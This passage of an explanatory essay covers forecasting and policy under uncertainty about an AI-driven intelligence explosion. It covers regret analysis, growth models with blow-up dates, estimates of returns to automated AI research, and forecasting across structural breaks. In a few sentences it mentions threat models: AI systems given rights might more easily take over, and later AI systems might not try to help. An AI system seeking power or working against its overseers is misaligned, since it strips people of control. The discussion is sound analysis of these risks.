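| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Plan C is nearly as good as the best plan in each future, though it is the best in neither. A planner who wants to minimize her largest regret will choose it, and she needs no probabilities to do so.

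Someone who prefers to use expected value can let p be the probability of the explosive future. The expected scores are then

$$E_A=10-10p,\qquad E_B=4+4p,\qquad E_C=8-2p.$$

Plan C beats A when p, the probability of an explosive future, is above 0.25, and beats B when p is below two thirds. Two officials who put p at 30 and 60 per cent can therefore agree on Plan C without settling their disagreement. They would need to keep arguing only if one of them put p outside that range.

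This result depends on the scores. If the basic income takes too long to start and plan C scores only 3 in the explosive future, plan C has the highest expected value only when p is between 0.40 and about 0.44. A staged plan is attractive because its later stage is supposed to work almost as well as acting at once. A faster transition makes this harder to achieve.

The planners may also have left out a future. Suppose AI pushes wages down to almost nothing but most people keep their jobs, so unemployment never reaches 12 per cent and the government never starts paying the basic income. Suppose plans A, B and C score 1, 7 and 0 in this future. Plan C has a regret of 7 here, and the plans' largest regrets become 8, 6 and 7, so the planners should choose B.

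Using expected value makes the choice less fragile but doesn't solve the problem. If the gradual and explosive futures are equally likely, plan C remains the best choice only while the missing future has a probability below one in eight. Planners who haven't thought of that future face a problem of unawareness and can't make this comparison. They might still notice that plan C depends entirely on one warning sign, and add falling wages as a second trigger.

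Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding a losing plan to the list can change which plan wins. Suppose someone suggests plan D, in which the government takes over the AI companies and shares out their profits, and the planners score it at −10 in the gradual future and 15 in the explosive one. The largest regrets for A, B, C and D are now 15, 7, 9 and 20, so the rule selects B, although it selected C before D was added. This is a good reason to use regret to find a plan's weaknesses but not to make the final decision.

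### Preparing for problems nobody has listed

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to the years around an intelligence explosion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, and hard decisions to arrive faster than human institutions can handle them. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

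They list many challenges, including new weapons, people who use AI to seize power, and the rights of digital minds, and say that the list is incomplete. Technologies that nobody has imagined "might be most of them", and new ideas in science and philosophy are even harder to predict. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed many of the most important problems.

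One response is to leave these problems to later AI systems, which should be much better at solving them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is often right. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, it makes little sense to spend heavily on searching by hand now. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

But waiting fails when a problem comes before the AI that could solve it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and it would then own the better systems that came later. Waiting also fails when the chance to act passes before that AI arrives. Governments may take years to negotiate a treaty, and an early agreement on how to use outer space could last for decades. Both exceptions are convincing. People who defer a problem also rely on later AI systems trying to help and on leaders taking the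 systems' advice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above a half, and think it could quite possibly start in the next ten years, but their case for preparing doesn't depend on an exact figure. They argue that much of the preparation takes few resources, and compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke coming under the kitchen door. If a measure's benefit in an intelligence explosion would be 50 times the resources it takes, it is worth taking at any probability above 2 per cent.

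This argument works well for measures such as training civil servants to use AI. It is less convincing for some of their other proposals, because a plan with significant drawbacks or risks needs a better estimate of how likely it is to help. Slowing down an intelligence explosion could delay new medicines, and they admit that giving rights to AI systems might make it easier for those systems to take over.

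For problems nobody has thought of, people who hold this view recommend improving decisions in general and being willing to change course. This seems the best anyone can do, but it is hard to tell whether such measures are working. A better advice service would also help a government with bad aims.

### Triggers and indicators

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives more detailed advice on how to act when forecasters disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. AI models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The report compares forecasts to the scenarios used by military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal.

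People often argue for preparing early because they think too little preparation would do more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues accept that this argument has some merit but warn that it could justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules might favour large companies and prevent useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They therefore distinguish policies useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, from policies that make sense only if powerful AI comes soon.

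They also match the timing of a policy to its purpose. Governments should respond to dangerous capabilities as soon as a model demonstrates them, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They should fund research and training continuously, whatever they think about timelines. Policies for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments must build the payment systems years earlier. This is the same idea as plan C.

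To show governments what to watch, the report lists five indicators:

| Indicator | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Performance on reasoning problems unlike the training data | Whether present methods can produce general reasoning |
| Share of AI research that AI systems do | Whether progress in AI will speed itself up |
| Productivity gains and how deeply firms use AI | How quickly new capabilities change the economy |
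| Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still give better models | Whether present methods are running into diminishing returns |
| Performance on tasks such as cyberattacks and biological research | Whether AI has become dangerous in practice |

Sarma and colleagues advise against letting these indicators trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed several milestones that would once have seemed astonishing, and policy hardly changed. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance. The report does suggest triggers for reassessment. For example, planners who expect slow progress should think again if AI systems are doing more than half of AI research.

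MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest an agreed sign that an intelligence explosion has begun: AI doing 50 per cent of AI researchers' work. This warning might come early. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50 per cent, and ten times as fast only at 90 per cent. How much time the warning gives depends on how quickly the share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, which nobody knows.

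Leaving the response to judgement is also risky, because officials can always find a reason to wait longer. Indicators also go out of date quickly. The report, which describes the position in early 2026, puts AI models well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, OpenAI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier. A government that reviewed its plans annually could have missed the whole change.

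The report's advice is also robust only for people who share its aims. One aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI, which planners in other countries may not want. Most of the report's framework concerns the years before the transition, and Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation will not be finished in time.

### The singularity as a veil of ignorance

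Some people have tried to derive a definite forecast from their ignorance by adapting an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if a "veil of ignorance" hid their own place in it. On this argument, a singularity would put everyone behind a real veil. The more change a person expects, the less she can infer about her future position from her present one, and the more she should expect the life of someone picked at random. An American with an after-tax income of $80,000 should therefore lower her expectations towards the American median of about $30,000, and if she expects even greater change, towards the world median of about $3,500.

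Someone who expects great change can reasonably widen her range of possible incomes. But the argument then relies on today's distribution to predict a particular income for her. Even if her place in the later world is random, her income will depend on that world's distribution. If AI makes everyone a hundred times richer, or makes human labour worthless, today's median won't help predict her income.

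Her answer also depends on which group she imagines being picked from. As the expected change grows, she widens the group from Americans to everyone alive, then to everyone who has ever lived, and even to other animals. Each group is worse off than the one before, which makes her conclusion gloomy. She could just as well have included people who might live in a much richer future.

Even if today's incomes were the right ones to use, expected income should be calculated from the mean rather than the median. Suppose ten people earn 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 21 and 50 thousand dollars. The median is 3,500 dollars, but someone with an equal chance of each income has an expected income of 10,000. The transition also might not reassign incomes at random, since people who own shares in AI companies or are citizens of powerful countries may well keep much of their advantage.

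Rawls thought the people behind his veil of ignorance would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might hold, so he did not let them assume an equal chance of each. Without probabilities, he thought, they would choose rules that made the worst position as good as possible. The version that uses a randomly picked person replaces this deep uncertainty with a single probability distribution.

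MacAskill and Moorhouse use the veil more modestly. As long as neither the United States nor China knows which will build superintelligence first, each has a reason to agree that the winner will share the benefits, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Suppose the value of a share is proportional to its square root. A country with a probability p of winning everything will then accept any guaranteed share above p². If the race is even, each country will accept a little over 25 per cent, which leaves almost half of the total to bargain over.

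Neither country needs an exact probability for this to work, since there is something to bargain over whenever both could win. But the amount shrinks as the race becomes one-sided. Once one country is 99 per cent likely to win, it will demand about 98 per cent of everything, leaving only about 2 per cent to bargain over. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the promise to share would be very hard to make credible, because the winner would no longer have any incentive to keep it.

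## Whether growth data from before the transition say anything about after it

Nobody has been through a transition of this kind, but records and reconstructions of population and economic growth go back thousands of years. Growth sped up over most of that time. If it kept speeding up in the same way, output would become infinite on a particular date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it seems to offer a way to calculate the date of the transition from past growth.

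### How growth can reach infinity by a fixed date

Let y be the output of the world economy. A simple equation for its growth is

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=a\,y^{1+b},$$

where a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is a times y to the power of b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and y grows exponentially. If b is positive, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas.

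To solve the equation, put everything involving y on one side and integrate from today, when t is 0 and output is y₀:

$$\int_{y_0}^{y}\frac{dy'}{y'^{\,1+b}}=\int_0^t a\,dt' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{y_0^{-b}-y^{-b}}{b}=a\,t.$$

Today's growth rate is g = a·y₀^b. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$y(t)=y_0\,(1-b\,g\,t)^{-1/b}.$$

Output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at the blow-up time

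$$t^*=\frac{1}{b\,g}.$$

If the economy is growing at 3 per cent a year, the singularity is about 67 years away for b = 0.5 and 133 years for b = 0.25. If b is zero or negative, it never happens.

Output reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling is shorter than the last. With b = 0.5, the first doubling takes 19.5 years and each later one takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next two take 13.8 and 9.8 years, and infinitely many fit into 67 years. Most of the growth comes at the end. Output is 100 times today's level after 60 years, compared with 6 times if growth had stayed at 3 per cent, and 10,000 times after 66 years.

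The date of the blow-up is sensitive to b. The blow-up is 56 to 83 years away if b is between 0.4 and 0.6, but 667 years away if b is 0.05. If b is below zero, there is no blow-up, so a forecaster who can't determine whether b is slightly above or below zero can't say whether one will occur.

The date also depends on the form of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a more general test. If dy/dt is any positive function f(y), the time needed to reach infinity is

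$$t^*=\int_{y_0}^{\infty}\frac{dy}{f(y)},$$

and there is a blow-up only if this integral is finite. For f(y) = y·log y it is infinite. Output then grows faster than any exponential but is still finite in every year.

Suppose one economy follows the power law above with b = 0.5, and in another the growth rate itself grows exponentially at 1.5 per cent a year. Both start out growing at 3 per cent a year and accelerating equally fast. After 20 years the first is growing at 4.3 per cent and the second at 4.0 per cent, a difference that a single recession could hide. After 60 years the rates are 30 and 7.4 per cent. Output in the first economy becomes infinite in year 67, while in the second it stays finite. Two decades of data might therefore fit both equations about equally well and leave open the most important question, whether growth leads to a singularity.

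### Why the mean forecast can be infinite

A forecaster will usually be unsure of b. Suppose she thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, today's growth rate is 3 per cent, and she wants to forecast output in 50 years. Output becomes infinite within that time if b is above two thirds, which has a probability of one in three, so her mean forecast is infinite. Her median forecast, which comes from b = 0.5, is 16 times today's output.

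The mean would be infinite even if the chance of a blow-up were one in a million, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is infinity. The median is finite as long as a blow-up by that year is less likely than not. In this example, the mean is still infinite if we leave out the futures that have already blown up, because the values in futures close to blowing up are so large that their average is also infinite.

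If the forecaster puts a ceiling on output because real output can't be infinite, her mean depends mostly on the ceiling. Suppose she gives blow-up a probability of 1 per cent. If she caps output at a million times today's level, that possibility alone adds 10,000 times today's output to her mean. If she caps it at a billion times, it adds 10 million times today's output. She can't work out which ceiling is right using data from a world with output near today's level.

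The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result about losses when he studied catastrophic climate change. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose its value rises 100-fold each time income falls to a tenth. Suppose also that a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance that people in a century will have a tenth of today's income, a 0.1 per cent chance that they will have a hundredth, and so on, with the probability divided by ten at each step. When she calculates the expected value of guaranteeing those people one more dollar, the first possibility contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, the second contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the third contributes 100. The sum grows without limit because the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly, a property statisticians call a fat tail.

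Weitzman's theorem explains why fat tails are hard to avoid. To judge how unlikely an extreme outcome is, a forecaster needs to know how variable the system is, and she has to estimate that from a limited record. Allowing for errors in the estimate fattens the tail. The forecast then depends mainly on extreme outcomes, about which the data contain the least information.

The two infinities affect decisions differently. If there is a limit to how much extra wealth can benefit people, infinite output has only finite value, and a planner can ignore the infinite mean. A limit on how bad things can get also makes Weitzman's sum finite, but someone has to choose that limit, and whether a costly precaution is worthwhile can depend on the choice.

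### A population formula due to blow up in November 2026

The best-known test of this method is a formula for world population that Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science*. They argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle, which compete for food and breed more slowly as they become crowded. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards and grow faster as a result. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and got

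$$N(t)=\frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}},$$

where t is the year. This is the solution derived above with b close to 1. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7 per cent, and the blow-up date, 13 November 2026, had a margin of error of 5.5 years.

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, compared with a United Nations estimate of about 3 billion. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, compared with a little over 6 billion, and 26.6 billion for 2020, compared with just under 8 billion. It gives roughly 1.7 trillion for early October 2026.

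World population growth stopped following the formula long before population totals fell behind it. Growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead of the formula's schedule in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. It had started ahead, and the slowdown took decades to use up the lead. Growth in 1994 was about half the 3 per cent a year that the formula required, but someone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula was still working well.

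Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes earlier growth as a loop in which more people produced more technology and better technology supported more people. The loop broke when people began having fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer led to larger families. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses the same change to explain why growth in world output accelerated for 10,000 years, while output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150.

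Von Foerster and colleagues predicted that the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They did not expect this to happen, and they wanted governments to prevent it by reducing the average family to a little over two children. Families have since shrunk to nearly that size.

But they were too confident about how far the pattern would hold. They wrote that they needed to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, which is roughly right in calendar years but not in doublings. Under their formula, population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times between 1958 and the blow-up. Their 5.5-year margin of error described only how precisely the data fixed the date if the formula was right, and made no allowance for a structural break.

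The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The three authors reported this and suggested that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

### Adding chance to the growth of world output

David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for a more careful way to extrapolate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) studies the growth of human society over many millennia. According to its abstract, his technical paper on the same work contains the first internally consistent statistical model of world economic history. In outline, Roodman adds random shocks to an equation like the one above, so that actual history is one of many paths the world economy could have taken.

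Shocks turn a single blow-up date into a range of dates. In the example with b = 0.5, a war that halved output today would cut the growth rate from 3 per cent to 2.1 per cent, because growth depends on output. The blow-up would then be 94 years away instead of 67. Favourable shocks would bring it closer. A forecaster can simulate many such paths to estimate how likely a blow-up is by any given year. In Roodman's fitted model, there is a 50 per cent chance of a blow-up before about 2047.

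This improves on a single date with a narrow margin of error, because the model treats plagues and booms as part of the process. However, it still assumes that one process has been running throughout, with the kinds of shocks seen in the past. Nobody measured the output of the ancient world, so the early figures are reconstructions, and they strongly affect how much growth appears to accelerate.

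Roodman did not take the projection literally either. He wrote that it is in tension with the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last two centuries, and that it essentially contradicts the laws of physics. He thought neither problem was a reason to dismiss the projection immediately, since economic theory explains accelerating growth better than constant growth. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up to the model, explosive growth led to collapse. He took the model's good fit as a sign that "the human system is unstable" more than as a sign that growth is bound to soar.

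### Growth in steps

The same history can also look like a few long periods of steady growth with rapid changes between them. Hanson (2000) modelled very long-run data to estimate the chances of a large change in the growth rate. Share prices were very high at the time, and he wanted to know whether looking back further than the last century could justify investors' optimism.

Hanson divides past economic growth into three modes. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years, the farming economy roughly every 900 years, and the industrial economy has recently doubled about every 15 years. The farming economy therefore grew about 250 times faster than the hunter-gatherer economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times faster than the farming economy. If another mode arrives and is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. If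 the estimate instead uses the mid-twentieth-century doubling time, which was closer to 6 years, the new doubling time falls to between one and two weeks.

Unlike the power law, this scheme gives an answer for the years after the transition. Growth settles at a new constant rate, and there is no infinity. (Models that switch between several such regimes can also represent a forecaster's uncertainty about which one she is in.)

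Hanson's estimate is weak because it comes from only two past speed-ups. Treating the logarithms of their ratios, 250 and 60, as draws from a normal distribution gives a standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next ratio that runs from a slowdown by a factor of about 50,000 to a speed-up by a factor of about 800 million. Hanson's estimate is far narrower, so most of its precision comes from assuming that the next change will resemble the earlier ones, which is disputed if the change comes from AI.

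### When AI does AI research

Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop that stopped in the 1960s. A richer society doesn't necessarily have more children, but it can buy more computers, and if computers could do research, buying more of them would add researchers. Several recent papers model this loop directly, using data on AI research rather than ancient populations.

They usually start with an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for a given result, and let L be the amount of research effort. Then

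$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The constant δ is researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time will duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

If humans do all the research, improving A doesn't add to L, and progress slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI systems do it all, the amount of research effort is the available computing power, C, multiplied by A, since more efficient software lets the same computers run more researchers. Replacing L with C·A gives

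$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

If C is held fixed, this is the growth equation from the start of the section, where b = λ − β. Progress accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, because b is then positive and the additional researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress continues at the same pace if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1.

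On its own, r doesn't determine how fast this happens. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and b is 0.1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is also 1.2 but b is 0.05, so from the same starting growth rate the blow-up takes twice as long.

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both tripled every year, r is 1. If efficiency tripled while effort only doubled, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. This method works when efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, as it roughly has, but it may stop working once AI changes that rate.

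In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider two factors besides r: how much research speeds up when AI systems first take it over completely, and how far software is from the limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year.

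*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, so the two papers aren't fully independent. The paper reports earlier estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

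In the simple power-law equation, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value when nine tenths of the time to the blow-up has passed. If that took 18 months, the equation would reach infinity two months later. Chan and colleagues don't predict such a blow-up. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which real systems could go through without approaching infinity.

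### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

AI systems already do some of the work, so economists can ask whether progress would now accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.) In their model it requires

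$$r\times(\text{effect of capability on research effort})\times(\text{effect of efficiency on capability})>1.$$

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume r is 1 and estimate from past models that the last factor is about 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive for the condition to hold.

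Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The reported gain is also probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research.

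This is the most useful calculation of its kind so far, but its estimate of 9 per cent a point is not far below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the effect would be 19 per cent a point, already above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. It falls to about 13 per cent if r is 1.2, the bottom of the range that Chan and colleagues report, and to about 8 per cent if r is 1.9.

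Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before and software efficiency is not, r is lower than the older data suggest. In a note for the research organisation METR, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and added that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

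### Whether the old returns would still apply

Even a precise estimate of r would come from years when humans did most of the research and companies kept buying more computers. Using it for a world where AI systems do the research assumes that those conditions did not affect r.

An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how this could go wrong. Let T be the computing power used to train a model. Researchers usually assume that capability depends on A × T, so that better algorithms (a higher A) can fully replace more computing. But some algorithms may be useful only at large scale. In an extreme case, capability would be the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. Suppose A and T have risen together from 1 to 100. Both formulas give the same capability throughout, ending at 10,000, so data from that period can't show which is right. If AI researchers then raise A to 10,000 while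 T stays at 100, capability rises to a million under the first formula and stays at 10,000 under the second.

Computing power also matters because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the biggest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at a much larger scale, and AI researchers might get better at designing them.

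Acceleration can also stop partway. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing, and AI is good at improving only the second. Even if AI eliminates the second stage, the total falls only from 100 to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI may get much better at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, before it gets better at most other work. AI research could then accelerate while the wider economy barely changed.

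Time may be the hardest limit to remove. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that capabilities can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each trip around the feedback loop approaches zero. If every generation of AI takes at least a month to build, there can be no more than 120 generations in ten years, and 120 finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. Training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would also shorten it, but it would still take some time. This is a strong argument against literally infinite capabilities but a much weaker one against change too fast for governments to follow, since a system that became twice as capable every month would be about 4,000 times as capable after a year.

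The loop can also include research outside software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several areas of research and let economic growth fund more of it. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of other research leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Chip factories and power supplies would take longer to expand than software would take to improve, but expanding them could keep progress going after software gains ran out.

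### What a blow-up date means

Growth models are most useful for dating events that happen while output is still finite. Davidson calls growth of more than 30 per cent a year explosive. In the example with b = 0.5, growth passes 30 per cent a year after 60 years, seven years before the blow-up, when output is 100 times today's. A forecaster can defend that date by arguing only that the equation will hold until then, without believing in infinite output.

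As in Vinge's metaphor, the blow-up time t* marks the failure of a simple model, so the equation must have stopped working by then. It isn't a forecast of when machines will surpass people or when the period after the transition will begin.

The equation doesn't describe the world after t* either, because its solution ends there. Putting a later date into the formula sometimes gives a number, but the number is meaningless. With b = 0.5, the formula gives an output 133 years from now exactly equal to today's. With b = 1, a date twice as far away as the blow-up gives the negative of today's output. Von Foerster's formula gives no real number for any date after 13 November 2026.

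A better model would include whatever eventually stops the growth, but the earlier data may contain almost no trace of it. Suppose output y has a ceiling K, and the true growth rate is the power-law rate multiplied by (1 − y/K). If K is a million times today's output, the ceiling lowers today's growth rate by one part in a million, which is far too little to detect. Today's data would look the same if K were a thousand times larger, or if output eventually peaked and then collapsed because resources ran out, as in Roodman's extended model. They would also look the same whether humans or machines ended up owning what the economy produced.

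The deadline can also be very late. Von Foerster's formula stopped describing population growth about sixty years before the date it gave.

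## A formal model of the uncertainty before and after the transition

A forecast for a fixed year, such as 2045, covers futures in which the transition has happened by then and futures in which it hasn't. A small model can separate a forecaster's uncertainty about whether the transition will have happened by that year from her uncertainty about what would happen in each case.

Let X be the natural logarithm of world output in 2045. A rise of 0.1 in X means about 10 per cent more output, and a rise of 2 means about 7.4 times as much. Let p be the probability that the transition has happened by then. Without the transition, X has a mean of μ₀ and a spread (its standard deviation, or roughly the typical distance from the mean) of σ₀. With it, the mean is μ₁ and the spread is σ₁. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, then gives

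$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=(1-p)\,\sigma_0^2+p\,\sigma_1^2+p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2.$$

The variance is the square of the overall spread. The last term comes from not knowing whether the transition will have happened, and the other two come from not knowing what each kind of world would be like.

For illustration, suppose that p is 0.3, the spread is 0.1 without the transition and 2 with it, and the means are 2 apart. Then

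$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=0.007+1.2+0.84\approx 2.05,$$

and the overall spread is 1.43. If the forecaster learns that the transition will have happened by 2045, her spread rises to 2. People usually become surer as they learn more, but this news rules out the futures she could forecast well. If she learns that it won't have happened, her spread falls to 0.1.

If outcomes after the transition are fairly predictable, with a spread of only 0.3, the variance is 0.007 + 0.027 + 0.84, or about 0.87, and 96 per cent of it comes from not knowing which kind of world it will be. News of the transition then cuts her spread from 0.93 to 0.3.

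In general, the news makes her less sure only if

$$\sigma_1^2>\sigma_0^2+p(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2,$$

which in this example means a spread above 1.1 after the transition. Two people can therefore agree about how likely the transition is and how much it would raise output on average, but disagree about whether hearing of it should make a forecaster more confident or less.

They will also disagree about distant years. The later the year, the more likely it is that the transition has happened. If nothing else in the example changes, the overall spread depends on p as follows:

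| Probability of the transition by that year | Overall spread if σ₁ = 2 | Overall spread if σ₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 1.43 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.02 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

If the later world is predictable, someone who expects the transition around the middle of the century could reasonably be less sure about 2050 than about 2100.

A mean and a spread can be a poor summary of such a forecast. In the predictable case, the forecaster's average for X corresponds to output about 1.8 times what it would be without the transition. She is nearly certain that output won't be close to this figure, because it is far too high for an ordinary future and far too low for the other kind. It would be more useful to publish p and a separate forecast for each kind of world. (The formula also requires the variance to be finite, which rules out growth equations that may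 reach infinity by the chosen year.)

### How likely the transition is

Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried in 2011 to work out which values of p a reasonable person could hold for the next hundred years. He divided Vinge's prediction into three events. In event A, people build computers with at least human intelligence. In event B, those computers rapidly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. In event C, this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since he took each event to require the one before it,

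$$P(C)=P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(A).$$

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could give A any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, B the same range if A happens, and C a range from 0.2 to 0.9 if B happens. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 per cent, and the high ends just over 70 per cent. He considered both figures extreme and expected moderate people to fall between about 1 and 50 per cent.

He avoided probabilities such as 0.01 or 0.99 because they imply a good understanding of the subject, and nobody understood human thought well enough. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100 per cent certain that they could spell a word spelled it correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

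A reader objected that the result depends on how many steps the argument has. If every doubtful step gets a probability between 20 and 80 per cent, for example, three steps give a combined probability between 0.8 and 51 per cent, and six steps give one between 0.006 and 26 per cent. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing, because the probabilities of the smaller steps must multiply to the probability of the original one. This is correct, but the smaller steps then need higher probabilities than the original. Someone who never gives a doubtful step a high probability will therefore get a lower answer by describing the argument in more detail.

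Another reader doubted that C requires B. Software with human-level intelligence could transform the world without becoming more intelligent, because people could copy it and run it quickly. If so, the product is too low.

Progress in AI since 2011 has made it hard to defend a probability of 0.1 for A. But even certainty about A would raise the bottom of Nielsen's range only from 0.2 to 2 per cent, since the other two probabilities could still be low.

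With the spread of 2 from the first example, the overall spread is 0.16 at the bottom of his range and 1.93 at the top. So even someone who gives the transition a one in 500 chance should have a noticeably larger forecast spread than the 0.1 she would have if she ignored it.

### Learning from earlier breaks

The spread after the transition is the hardest number in the model to justify, because nobody has data from that period. Economists face a smaller version of this problem when a structural break changes how interest rates or inflation behave.

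Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, developed a method for data that have broken several times before. In outline, it works like this:

1. Find the past breaks, and estimate how the series behaved in each period between them. Economists call these periods regimes.
2. Treat the parameters of each regime as random draws from one common distribution, and use all the regimes to estimate where that distribution is centred and how wide it is.
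3. Use the lengths of past regimes to estimate the chance that a new break will come each month.
4. Forecast with the current parameters in futures without a new break and with fresh draws from the common distribution in futures with one, then weight the forecasts by how likely those futures are.

A regime with a 97 per cent chance of surviving each month has a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year but only a 16 per cent chance of lasting five. A long-range forecast therefore depends mostly on the common distribution.

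Pesaran and his co-authors tested the method on the interest rate the US government pays on three-month loans. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast the next five years, during which the rate fell sharply. Their typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that don't allow for future breaks. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate landed in the most extreme tenth of the predicted range two thirds of the time under a forecast that assumed no new break, but never under theirs.

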